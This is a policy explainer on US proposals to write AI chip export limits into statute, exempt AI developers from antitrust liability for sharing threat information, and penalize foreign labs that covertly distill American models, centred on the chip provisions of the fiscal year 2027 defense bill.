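# Chip export controls in statute, antitrust exemptions for AI developers, and penalties for foreign AI labs

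## Background on export controls, antitrust law and model copying

Competition between American and foreign AI developers, mainly Chinese ones, has led to three proposals for changing US law. The first would write limits on exports of advanced AI chips into statute; a government agency now sets those limits by regulation. The second would exempt AI developers from antitrust liability when they share information about threats to their models. The third would punish foreign labs that covertly train their own models on the outputs of American models. The proposals draw on largely unrelated bodies of law, and much of the disagreement is about how those laws work in practice.

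The chips, mostly designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, do the arithmetic for training a model (adjusting its parameters using very large amounts of data) and for running it afterwards. The supply of this computing power is known as "compute". *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 analysis from the think tank American Action Forum, describes compute as one of the few ingredients of AI that are both scarce and open to supply-chain controls. China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, but US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 percent.

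### How an export limit comes about

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive. For chips, it did so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, provides that "the President shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction. Under its policy aims, the government is to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary to keep other countries from gaining significant military help that would harm US security, or to serve foreign policy. These aims are broad enough to let the executive decide what to restrict and how tightly.

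Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service study, trace the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. Later statutes had expiration dates, and Congress repeatedly let them lapse. For most of the 24 years before 2018, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiration date, so the executive no longer needs Congress to renew it periodically, and Congress has lost a regular occasion to bargain over the terms.

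The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers export controls day to day. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items described by their technical characteristics. Nearly all goods of US origin fall under the regulations even when they are not on that list, so BIS can also restrict a sale because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends. The Entity List, for example, names foreign parties and specifies which items nobody may send each of them without a license. For most of these parties, the license requirement applies to everything the regulations cover, including items that are not on the list of controlled items.

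An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, and the U.S. Code requires BIS to have a procedure for handling applications. According to Fergusson and colleagues, BIS has nine days to grant the application, give notice of a denial, ask for more information or refer the case to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. The agencies must finish their part within 90 days, but the President has no deadline. Congress has no role in licensing decisions. Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal offense.

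A statute, a rule and a license therefore differ most in who can undo them. Only another act of Congress can remove a limit written into a statute, unless the statute lets the executive waive it, but BIS can rewrite a rule. A license decides a single application under the review policy the rule sets for applications of that kind. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS can switch from one policy to the other without changing the list of controlled items.

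Export control rules are also easier to change than most federal rules. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft, take public comments and be ready to defend the result in court, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from those requirements. Before amending the regulations, the President must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress and explain why, but neither committee can stop the change. The export law that preceded the 2018 act contained a similar exemption, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded that the exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

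The executive branch has enough discretion to change chip policy without a vote in Congress, as it did repeatedly in 2025 and early 2026. Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Trump administration announced a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision by July. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the existing limits. In December 2025 the administration said it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, and in January 2026 BIS moved applications for that chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

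The same freedom lets the administration tighten controls suddenly. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities, and lifted the last of them after eighteen days of private negotiation with the company. In a letter about the episode, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) acknowledged that the security concerns may have been real, but warned of harm when standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

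The proposed remedy for this changeability is codification, which means writing a limit into statute. Congress set a precedent in the defense act for fiscal year 1999, when it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it was worried about technology reaching China. The AI Overwatch Act, the best-known chip bill of 2026, would ban outright the sale of the most advanced chips to China and certain other countries, and would give Congress a period in which to block licenses for less advanced ones.

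### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to forbid only unreasonable restraints, since every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw almost any contract. They have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers are illegal "per se", meaning that a court does not ask whether they did any harm or had a good motive. Courts judge nearly all other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's effects on competition. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants may then offer a justification, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with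 less harm.

The justification has to be about competition, which is a problem for safety arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work, because the Court would not accept a defense that competition itself was the danger. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* likewise concludes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" under the rule of reason. The people who wrote it helped develop the main bill for an exemption, so they have a stake in finding the present law inadequate, but the case law supports them on this point.

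The distinction separates two kinds of cooperation between AI developers. If two developers compare the accounts they suspect of abuse, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because they have not agreed on prices or output, and they would have a respectable defense. If they instead agree to hold back their next models for two months, that looks like a joint limit on output, which the Just Security article acknowledges could be illegal per se. The Collaboration Act, a bill the article supports, would protect both kinds of cooperation under certain conditions.

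The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against the same conduct. State attorneys general can also sue, and most states have their own antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs who prove injury collect treble damages (three times their actual loss) plus their lawyers' fees. A reassuring statement from the federal agencies therefore removes only part of a company's risk, because it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

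Companies have less federal reassurance than they did before late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, so it is little help to a security team dealing with an attack in progress.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to Google researchers who worked on image and speech recognition in 2015. A recognition model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities, which teaches it more than the correct labels alone would. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph an 80 percent chance of showing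 a wolf and a 19 percent chance of showing a husky, the student also learns that the two look alike.

The usual method with today's language models is simpler. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the replies and uses them as training data for the student. The developer needs only ordinary customer access to the teacher, not its parameters.

Most distillation is unremarkable. Google distills its larger models to make its small, fast Gemini Flash models because smaller models cost less to run. Academics distill commercial models for research, and companies mostly consider this legitimate as long as nobody uses the result to compete with them. Developers now routinely use text generated by one model as training data for another.

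US developers object to covert distillation, which means copying a model at scale, through disguised access, to build a rival product. Their terms of service forbid it. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published accounts of such copying. Anthropic's account, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to three Chinese firms. Toner notes that the companies classed this as a breach of their terms, "i.e. a contractual violation". Contract disputes do not normally call for national security legislation, so those who want penalties have to show why this one does.

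Part of their answer is that copying can weaken safeguards. The provider of a closed model, which customers can reach only through the provider's own service, can watch for misuse and block it. Just Security points out that these controls do not apply to a copy, and that the refusals trained into the original do not reliably carry over. If the copier then releases the copy as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and alter, users can cheaply remove any remaining refusals. The rest of their answer is that copying may shorten the time before hostile states and criminals have an equivalent model. If a model can help its users break into computer networks, defenders want that time to be as long as possible.

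It is uncertain how much distillation shortens the wait. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Distillation lets a lab speed up or skip certain stages of training, but it cannot reproduce a whole model, and the lab still needs engineers, chips and ideas of its own. Toner also warns that a company's measures against copying will probably flag some legitimate customers.

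### Why the proposals travel together

For a lab that is behind, computing power and the outputs of a leading model are partial substitutes. A lab with enough chips can run its own experiments and produce its own training data, but it can skip some of that work if it has enough of a better model's answers. If the US government restricts only chips, copied answers become more valuable to a lab short of compute, and if developers stop only the copying, the lab has more reason to buy, rent or smuggle chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in July 2026, when he said that distillation makes chip controls less effective (Quartz, 2026).

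Copying models, however, only partly substitutes for having chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, observes that a lab needs a certain minimum of compute to distill effectively, so a tighter chip limit would hamper copying too. If so, chip limits already prevent some of the copying that the penalties target, and the penalties add somewhat less than they would if copying were a full substitute for chips. The paper gives no figure for the minimum.

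The antitrust proposal addresses the problem that no single company can see all of the copying. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which leading US developers share safety and security information, has testified that the evidence is spread across many firms. Penalties also depend on that evidence, because a government that wants to punish a lab has to show which lab did the copying, and developers hold most of the records.

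Few have explicitly asked for all three measures, though Anthropic comes closest. Its May paper calls for tighter chip controls and better enforcement, for Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks are illegal", and for easier sharing of threat information between American labs. But the paper does not mention antitrust law or ask for chip limits to be put in statute. The company's position on chips has since done it some political harm. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the company was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council, a large Washington trade association. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the three measures, because all of them would hold back its Chinese competitors, whereas Nvidia and AMD make money by selling to those firms.

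Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has backed two of the three policies. He introduced the Collaboration Act with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026), Banks was also to join Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a bill against selling certain AI chips to China.

A person can support one of these measures without supporting the others. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, months after it had opened the way for H200 sales. According to Khawam, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, favored the sales because he thought it better to preserve US leverage by having Chinese AI run on American chips than to push China into building its own. Someone who holds that view can still want to stop distillation.

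### Main events, 2022 to 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS issues its first broad limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration announces a ban on H20 sales to China, which it reverses by July.
- **December 2025:** The administration says it will allow sales of the more powerful H200.
- **21 January 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2.
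- **22 April 2026:** The Senate Judiciary Committee holds a hearing on Chinese theft of US technology, at which Toner testifies on distillation.
- **30 June 2026:** The administration lifts its remaining export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **23 July 2026:** Sponsors from both parties introduce the Collaboration Act in the House and Senate.
- **8 December 2026:** The negotiated text of the defense bill, the annual military policy act for fiscal year 2027, bears this date and contains three chip export measures. Reports put a vote days away.

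## What the chip provisions in the 2027 defense bill would do

The negotiated text of the defense bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, includes three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would limit which AI chips American companies may sell to China. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling China some chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track chips after export, to curb smuggling. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that the House could vote on the bill that week.

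Versions of the AI Overwatch Act differ on how long to keep its central ban, which covers Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200, and anything as powerful. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a two-year ban in January 2026. The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which Banks introduced with Warren and four other senators, would impose a ban with no end date. The version in the negotiated text would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite.

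### How the bill measures a chip

The Senate bill sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", a measure from BIS's existing rules. It is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in running a neural network, as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

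Because the score is multiplied by bit length, a manufacturer cannot lower it by picking a different number format. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the product is 16,000 either way.

Nvidia often advertises its chips' speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zeros. BIS uses the "dense" speed, which is half as high because the chip skips nothing. Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the dense figure is 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The same calculation gives 296 × 8 = 2,368 for the H20 and 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip for data centers.

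A second measure, performance density, divides this score by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Without it, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and leave the buyer to link them. The H20 and H200 use the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon and have densities of 2.9 and 19.4, respectively. The B200 joins two pieces with a combined area of roughly 1,600 square millimeters and has a density of about 22.5.

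| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | License possible |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | License possible |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 22.5 | 8,000 | Banned |

### Which chips and which buyers

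The U.S. Senate bill would require a license for any "covered" chip. A chip would be covered if it had a score of at least 4,800, a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 narrowly misses the last two tests, with a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

The H20 would still need a license because the bill also counts bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of the chip. Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second is enough to require a license, and the H20 has almost three times that. When a model answers a user, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 runs models better than its arithmetic score suggests.

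These thresholds would apply alongside BIS's own list of controlled items. BIS could add chips to its list, but removing a chip would not exempt it from the license requirement if it still met the thresholds in the statute.

BIS would have to refuse every license for a "restricted" chip, meaning one with a score of at least 21,000, or a density of at least 21 and a score of at least 1,600. The B200 is over both the 21,000 score limit and the density limit, and the H200 is under both. BIS also set a score of 21,000 as the ceiling for chips that qualify for case-by-case review under its January 2026 rule. For chips already on the market, the Senate bill would largely write the Trump administration's dividing line into law.

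The bill is much stricter about new chips. Any data center chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would be restricted if it scored 4,800 or more, or at the lower scores if it met the density tests. Nvidia could keep applying to sell the H200, but it could not design a successor with the same performance for the Chinese market. It could still design a chip like the H20, with modest processing power and fast memory, and apply for a license to sell it.

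The bill does not cover ordinary central processors or chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards. BIS could still control these by rule.

The ban and the license requirement would apply to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others from BIS's list of countries under US arms embargoes. A buyer counts as Chinese if it is located in China, or if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would face the same limits as a buyer in Shanghai. BIS also could not issue general licenses, which let exporters sell without applying for each sale.

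### One H200 application, now and under the bill

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS will consider the application on its merits only if the sale meets several conditions. Nvidia must certify that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips. The total processing performance of the H200s it ships to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to keep out prohibited users.

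The application then goes through the usual interagency review. If the reviewing departments agree, BIS can issue the license without telling Congress.

Few such sales are taking place. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors not to expect revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia did make $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

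Any license Nvidia held for H200 sales to China would end on the day the Senate bill became law, and BIS would have to reject new applications within one business day. This freeze would last until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a report on how the United States should compete with China in AI.

The bill sets no deadline for that report, so the executive branch would decide how long the freeze lasts. An administration could finish the report in a few weeks if it wanted to sell H200s, or take years if it opposed the sales. In the report, the Commerce Department would have to determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own AI chips if its companies could buy American ones, a question that bears directly on David Sacks's argument for selling.

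Once the freeze ended, Nvidia could apply again. If BIS wanted to approve the sale, it would have to send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application, the proposed license, the quantity, the buyer's identity and any conditions. It would also have to certify four things, with the analysis behind each:

- The sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
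- The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including Americans' access to the chips and to their main components.
- It will not harm the US lead over China in total installed processing power.
- It will not harm US national security.

The certification about the buyer looks the hardest to give honestly, because it covers the buyer's future conduct and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Where a country has such a law, the bill would require BIS to explain how the license conditions deal with it. BIS would decide how strictly to read the certification requirement. Probably no large Chinese cloud company would qualify on a strict reading, but a loose one would let an official sign on the strength of contract terms and promised inspections.

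The certification about processing power has a similar problem. The order for 10,000 H200s adds up to about 158 million points of total processing performance, as much as some 4,400 B200s. Any sale of that kind narrows the American lead a little, and no single sale narrows it much. The Senate bill puts no cap on quantities, so this certification is its main check on a buyer who makes up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. (The existing BIS rule does have a cap.)

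The two committees would then have at least 30 days before BIS could issue the license, or 60 days for submissions between 10 July and 7 September, a period that covers Congress's summer recess. If the agencies used all of their 90 days, Nvidia would wait about four months for an answer, or five in summer. The Senate bill contains no special procedure for blocking a license during that time, so it guarantees Congress only information and a delay.

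### How long the limits would last

The U.S. Senate bill has no sunset clause, but BIS could change the ban's technical thresholds, including the one that separates an H200 from a Blackwell chip, starting 24 months after the Commerce Department delivered its strategy. BIS would have to consult the two committees at least 30 days ahead and update the strategy, and changes that adversely affect national security would not be allowed. The Commerce Department could not loosen the ban on its own, because a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, the first of the interagency bodies that settle licensing disputes, would also have to agree.

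If the President signed the defense bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would expire automatically around June 2028, and BIS could then consider Blackwell licenses as it now considers H200 licenses. To prevent sales after that, opponents would have to get another law through Congress or persuade the administration of the day, whereas under the Senate bill, officials who wanted to sell would have to gather support for a change. Faisal describes the ban as lasting "at least" 18 months, which may mean the text allows an extension.

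BIS rules already keep Blackwell chips from China, so a ban in statute would change little at first. It would mainly stop the administration from lifting those restrictions. The H200 is more contested, and how the bill would treat it depends on which parts of the Senate version survived the negotiations: the freeze, the cancellation of existing licenses or the strict treatment of new designs. Neither Faisal nor Shepardson and Freifeld report which did, though Faisal reports that the package included the 30-day window for Congress. According to McGuire, the negotiated text would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which would affect Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

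### An exemption for American cloud companies

One part of the Senate bill would loosen controls. BIS requires licenses for advanced chips going to many countries besides China, including Gulf states where American companies are building data centers. The bill would exempt a company that qualifies as a "trusted United States person" from those requirements if it or its subsidiary kept ownership and control of the chips. The exemption would not apply to chips bound for China, Hong Kong, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

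BIS would have 90 days to write the standards for this status. To qualify, a company would need to protect its chips from theft and unauthorized remote use, check who its customers are, and submit to yearly audits or attestations. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company, and it could not place most of its computing power outside the United States. BIS would also have to consider extending the program to certain allied countries. Large American cloud companies could gain a good deal because they could build abroad without waiting for licenses, which gives them a reason to support a bill that restricts chipmakers.

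### The MATCH Act and chipmaking equipment

Limits on chip sales matter less if China can make comparable chips itself. The MATCH Act would restrict the foreign machines it needs to do that. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill would target immersion deep ultraviolet lithography systems and support for equipment already in China. Immersion systems print circuit patterns on silicon by shining ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, which allows finer patterns than the same light could print through air. Chinese chipmakers depend on these systems because they cannot buy the more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines.

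The leading maker of these machines is ASML, a Dutch company, so limiting American exporters alone would not be enough. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to bring their export controls into line. The bill's leverage comes from the American technology inside the machines. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiated version is softer than the original. That version would still stop manufacturers from selling China several advanced tools that it can buy today, if those tools relied on American technology.

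At least part of the softening concerns servicing. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually disable machines that Chinese factories already own. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement that ASML and similar companies get US permission before servicing restricted tools in China. That would return the decision to the licensing officials whose discretion the chip provisions are meant to limit.

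ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in November, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, that the Dutch government considered the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners. The objection matters because the 150-day period works best if allied governments choose to cooperate.

### Earlier designs

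Members of Congress tried several other ways of limiting chip sales before settling on the AI Overwatch Act. The approaches differ mainly in how much they would leave BIS to decide.

| Bill | Main provision | Part played by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | US buyers get first priority for advanced chips | None in individual sales |
| SAFE Chips Act | BIS must refuse licenses for chips above the existing limits for 30 months | Sets the freeze |
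| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act | No shipment without approval from Congress | Approves each shipment |
| RESTRICT Act | A limit on advanced chip sales to China in statute | Sets the limit |
| AI Overwatch Act (Senate bill) | Permanent ban on the most powerful chips; certified licenses for others | Receives 30 days' notice of each license |

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to supply American companies before customers in China and other adversary countries, according to a news report reproduced on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Its effect on exports would have depended on chip supply rather than chip capability, with severe restrictions during a shortage and almost none during a glut.

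The SAFE Chips Act would freeze chip export limits. Sponsors introduced it in early December 2025, when China could not yet buy the H200, so a freeze then would have kept the H200 out of China until mid-2028. After that, the executive branch would again have decided whether to allow sales.

The No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act goes furthest, because it would block a proposed shipment unless Congress approved it. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a license can go ahead if Congress does nothing for 30 days. Congress finds it hard to pass anything quickly, so requiring its approval would come close to a ban in practice.

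The Senate's AI Overwatch bill includes parts of these designs. Its certification about Americans' access to chips serves the same purpose as the GAIN AI Act. Its freeze on H200 licenses resembles the SAFE Chips Act, but it is less certain when the freeze would end.

### From the H200 decision to the negotiated text

The GAIN AI Act came close to passing in 2025 as part of the 2026 defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out of the negotiated text they released on 7 December 2025. Faisal reports that Nvidia had lobbied for its removal with White House backing. The next day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.

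The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, eight days after BIS announced its new rule on H200 licenses. The vote showed that many Republicans were willing to limit their own President's policy, but it did not bind the full House or the Senate.

The sponsors then turned to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on 16 June. In mid-July, Banks secured a place in it for his bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that his bill, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act would all be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble for debate by the full chamber. The House passed its own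 defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The bill that might carry the chip measures therefore lacked the broad support they had.

Shepardson and Freifeld write that the chip measures gained momentum in the fall after revelations that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an affair with a former executive of the company Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. The Commerce Department responded before Congress did. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported on 16 November that the department had issued a new rule, effective without the usual wait for public comments. The rule moved policy in the direction Congress wanted, but again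 by regulation rather than statute.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. He agreed on 3 December to let the three measures into the defense bill, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. At the hearing, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall the comment Banks was asking about.

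On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act, the equipment measure, might be delayed until the following year. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the text released later that day included it.

The chip provisions are in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican. The House form of the negotiated text is time-stamped 5:30 p.m. on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text the same day and described it as a product of the committee's June bill and the bill the House passed in July. Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text as of that date. The chip provisions can become law only if both chambers pass identical text and the President signs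 it or Congress overrides a veto.

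## The case for putting chip limits in statute

Supporters of the chip bills argue that the executive has changed its rules too often for anyone to rely on them. Elizabeth Warren said in September 2026 that Congress should not let "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang negotiate away our export controls". She wants Congress to set the policy in legislation instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and Beijing, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and leads the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, told an industry audience in February that he would work to "codify" export controls. He wants "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

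Jim Banks describes his bill more gently. In March he said Congress must pass stricter controls (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges*, 2026). By December he was presenting the bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy" (WBIW, *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA*, 2026). That framing lets Republicans vote for the bill without criticizing the President, though a statutory ban only matters if this President or a later one might otherwise lift the existing ban.

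Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute.

### Four years of changes

The supporters' main evidence is the record of the rules since October 2022.

| Date | Change | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and similar chips | China's use of such chips in weapons design, military planning and surveillance |
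| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds cover the A800 and H800 | Chipmakers had designed products around the 2022 limits |
| 13 January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" sets license requirements worldwide and caps for most countries | Smuggling through third countries; keeping the most advanced AI in American and allied hands |
| April 2025 | The government requires licenses for the H20 | The risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers |
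| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule | Burdens on American companies; offense to countries facing caps |
| July 2025 | The government promises H20 licenses | Competition with Huawei; a trade deal covering rare earth magnets |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 sales, with 25 percent for the government | American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS moves H200 applications to case-by-case review | Carrying out the December decision, with conditions on buyers and quantities |

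Nvidia responded to each of the first two changes by designing chips that fell outside the limits. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed those connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the originals. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test and added the performance density measure that the current bills use, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

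These early changes are weak evidence for a statute. The Biden administration was tightening its rules to keep up with new products, which an agency can do faster than Congress. The bills partly allow for this, because they would let BIS control more chips than the statute requires.

The diffusion rule supports the argument better. The Biden administration announced it a week before leaving office. It set no caps for 18 close allies and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. They had spent four months preparing when BIS told them, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule.

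The H20 reversal is the supporters' best example because the government changed its position within three months, although the chip had not changed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and the parts it had committed to buy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said sales were returning partly as a term of a deal to get rare earth magnets from China. If the April decision was based on a serious security risk, getting the magnets did not reduce that risk.

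So far the reversals have led to few chip sales in China. China told its companies not to buy the H20, as Khawam describes, and hesitated again over the H200. The administration granted H200 licenses in May 2026, but Nvidia reported that sales of the chip in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call. Khawam puts the January rule's ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Beijing's reluctance accounts for much of the gap between that ceiling and actual sales, and Beijing could also reverse its policy.

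### The 25 percent charge

The government first asked for a share of chip revenue in August 2025. Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of its China revenue from the H20, and AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308, in return for export licenses. For the H200, the share rose to 25 percent.

Critics point to two legal obstacles. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

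The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters for services, but in 1998 it struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo because the amount depended on the cargo's value instead of the exporter's use of the harbor. If Nvidia sold 10,000 H200s to China at $30,000 each, a 25 percent share would come to $75 million, far more than it costs BIS to process an application. Since the charge rises with the value of the sale, it looks much more like a tax than a fee for a service.

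The administration has tried to avoid the problem by collecting the money as an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the tariff is due when they enter the United States for the laboratory tests that BIS requires. The constitutional ban covers only exports, and a 1962 trade law gives the President broad power to restrict imports on national security grounds.

Khawam notes that critics also question the tariff's legality. Their best argument is probably that the chips pass through the United States only because the license conditions require it, so the tariff functions as an export tax. It may be hard to get a court to decide, because Nvidia and AMD, which have the clearest grounds to sue, also want the licenses.

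The charge strengthens the political case for a statute, because it gives the government revenue from approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. A flat ban would remove that incentive for the chips it covers, but the incentive could remain for the H200. Mast's June 2026 version of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would be part of the Export Control Reform Act, so the existing ban on license fees would apply to it, but it does not mention tariffs.

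### Bargaining with export limits

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call. Besides the chips China gains in any one deal, supporters of statutory limits worry that Washington's willingness to trade the limits away gives China a reason to find something to offer in exchange.

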